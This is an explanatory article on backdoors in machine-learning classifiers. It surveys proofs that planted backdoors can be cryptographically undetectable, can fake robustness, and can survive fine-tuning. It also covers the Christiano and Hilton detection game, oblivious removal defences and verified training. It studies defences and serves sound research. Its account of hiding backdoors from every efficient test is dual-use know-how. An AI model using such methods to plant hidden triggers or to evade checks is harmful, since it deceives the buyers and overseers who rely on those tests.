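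In the white-box version, the tester has all the weights and the training data. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker follows the honest training procedure on honest data, and only replaces the random weights with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Any efficient test that could tell these weights from truly random ones would solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe this problem is too hard even for quantum computers, and base new encryption systems on it.

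The attacker activates this backdoor by adding the key to the input. The same key works for every input, so it is a universal perturbation, but no efficient test on the model can show that somebody planted it. The key is easier to reuse than a signature, because anyone with one altered input and its original can work out the key.

A model can also seem robust when it isn't. Suppose someone invents a training method whose classifiers have no adversarial examples. An attacker with an undetectable backdoor for that method can deliver a classifier that passes the same tests as an honestly trained one, but anyone who holds the backdoor key can compute an adversarial example for every input. The signature backdoor works for any training method, so no efficient test based on queries alone can certify that a classifier from an untrusted source is robust.

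Goldwasser and colleagues list several differences between their backdoors and natural adversarial examples, which anyone can look for. Using one of their backdoors requires a key, and the changes to the input are much smaller, of the order of d^ε for a small ε, compared with √d for natural examples, where d is the number of input values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, d^0.1 is only about 3, less than a hundredth of √d, though such formulas leave out constant factors. These differences don't help a tester, because an efficient way to find the unusually small changes without the key would itself be a test for the backdoor, which the proof rules out.

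The white-box networks are very different from modern image classifiers, in which training changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They proved that the signature backdoor can, because an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that further training by gradient descent leaves all its weights unchanged. A user would probably notice that fine-tuning such a network had no effect.

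### Detection as a game with a random trigger

These proofs concern tests on a model alone. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender a particular input as well, and ask whether the defender can tell if it is a trigger. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original two-class classifier f from a class F.
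2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, and may disagree on at most a share ε of the inputs in D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random and chosen after f. Otherwise the attacker could swap the two classifiers' roles, since each is a slightly altered copy of the other and nothing in the functions themselves makes either one the original. Christiano and colleagues also use this framework to relate backdoors to adversarial examples. An attacker making an adversarial example needs an input similar to the original input, and one making a backdoor needs a model whose outputs are similar to the original model's.

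With unlimited computing time, the highest probability of a correct answer that a defender can guarantee is:

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ( VC(F) · ε ) )

VC(F) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of labels. Θ means the formula is exact up to a constant factor. Detection is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F), so the backdoors that change the fewest labels are the easiest to catch.

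The defender's strategy explains this result. The defender draws a random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect model, trains a new classifier on them, and checks what label it predicts for the suspect input. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the suspect model's label. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor changes one label in 100,000. A sample of about 20,000 inputs contains a changed label at most a fifth of the time, and is large enough to train an accurate classifier. By the bound in the proof, the defender is wrong only about 0.15% of the time. If the backdoor changed more labels, the defender would need smaller samples to avoid them, and the new classifiers would be less accurate.

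If the function class is very flexible, the attacker can change the label of one input without changing any others. The other inputs then give no information about what that label should have been. Large neural networks can fit great numbers of arbitrary labels, so for them the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect a tiny share of inputs.

The strategy can also take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast version exists whenever the class is fast to learn. But no fast detector exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from, and an attacker can use it to hide the exception for x*. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a program scrambled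 in this way, although a trained network may be hard to read for other reasons.

Decision trees are easier to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and assigns a label at the end. To make an exception for one rare input, it needs many tests. If both results of each test are equally likely, only about one input in a million reaches a particular endpoint after 20 tests. A tree with 1,000 endpoints therefore sends at most about 0.1% of inputs to endpoints that deep, so the defender can treat a long path as a warning. This check takes no longer than running the tree once. Like the work of Karayalçin and colleagues on trigger directions in vision transformers, it examines how the model reached its answer, but it is also supported by a proof. Christiano and colleagues say that few such defences are known.

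The guarantees don't directly apply to a backdoor triggered by a yellow square sticker on a stop sign, because the attacker chooses that trigger, whereas the trigger in the game is random.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

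They borrow a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 37 + 25. The user picks a random number u and asks for the sum indirectly:

P( P(37 + u) + P(25 − u) )

If u is 58, the inner answers are 95 and 67. Their sum is 162, which leaves 62, the correct answer. The program almost never receives the question that the attacker corrupted. If it also makes mistakes elsewhere, the user can repeat the calculation with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

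The same idea works for a model if the true labels nearly follow a rule that connects different inputs. If the labels are close to a linear function, for example, the defender can work out the label of x* from the model's answers at other points. Goldwasser and colleagues choose these points so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random draw from the ordinary data. The model is accurate on most such data, so an attacker gains little by corrupting only x* and its surroundings. Goldwasser and colleagues also have similar methods for polynomials, and another that produces a whole clean model when the labels nearly follow certain simpler functions, including shallow decision trees.

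The methods make assumptions only about the true labels, so they work even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable. In this setting the attacker chooses x* but not the true labels, whereas in the game of Christiano and colleagues the attacker chooses the original function and x* is drawn at random. The defence guarantees nearly the same answer whether or not the model had a backdoor, and good accuracy on average, but it does not guarantee the correct label for every input.

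The obstacle for image classifiers is finding a suitable rule. Nobody has shown that the label "stop sign" is close to a linear function or a simple polynomial of the pixels, and if it were, deep networks would be largely unnecessary. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

Randomized smoothing, which averages the model's answers over several noisy copies of the input, needs a weaker assumption. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it removes the effect of all changes well below a chosen size, whether they exploit a natural weakness or a planted one, and that it lowers average accuracy only slightly if the true labels vary smoothly. But an attacker who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can also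 corrupt the model's answers in a whole neighbourhood around one chosen input, so that averaging over it still gives the wrong answer. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which limits the average error but not the error on an input the attacker picked.

### Checking how the model was made

If tests on the finished model can't reveal a backdoor, the buyer can try to control the training. A company can use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data. The white-box backdoor would pass this check, because the company follows the procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. The buyer must therefore also supply those numbers or have several parties, at least one of them honest, generate them together. According to the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, producing such proofs takes considerably more work than the training itself.

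Verified training mainly suits a buyer who needs only computing power from the company. A buyer who also relies on the company to choose the data and the method has no agreed procedure to check against. The proof also does not help if the agreed data already contains poisoned images, since training on them as agreed will still plant the backdoor.

Information about how a model was made can still help a defender who can't control the training. In the circuit example of Christiano and colleagues, no fast detector can recognize the trigger from the finished model and the input, but someone with the secret key used to build the model could recognize it easily. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender learns more about the model's construction.
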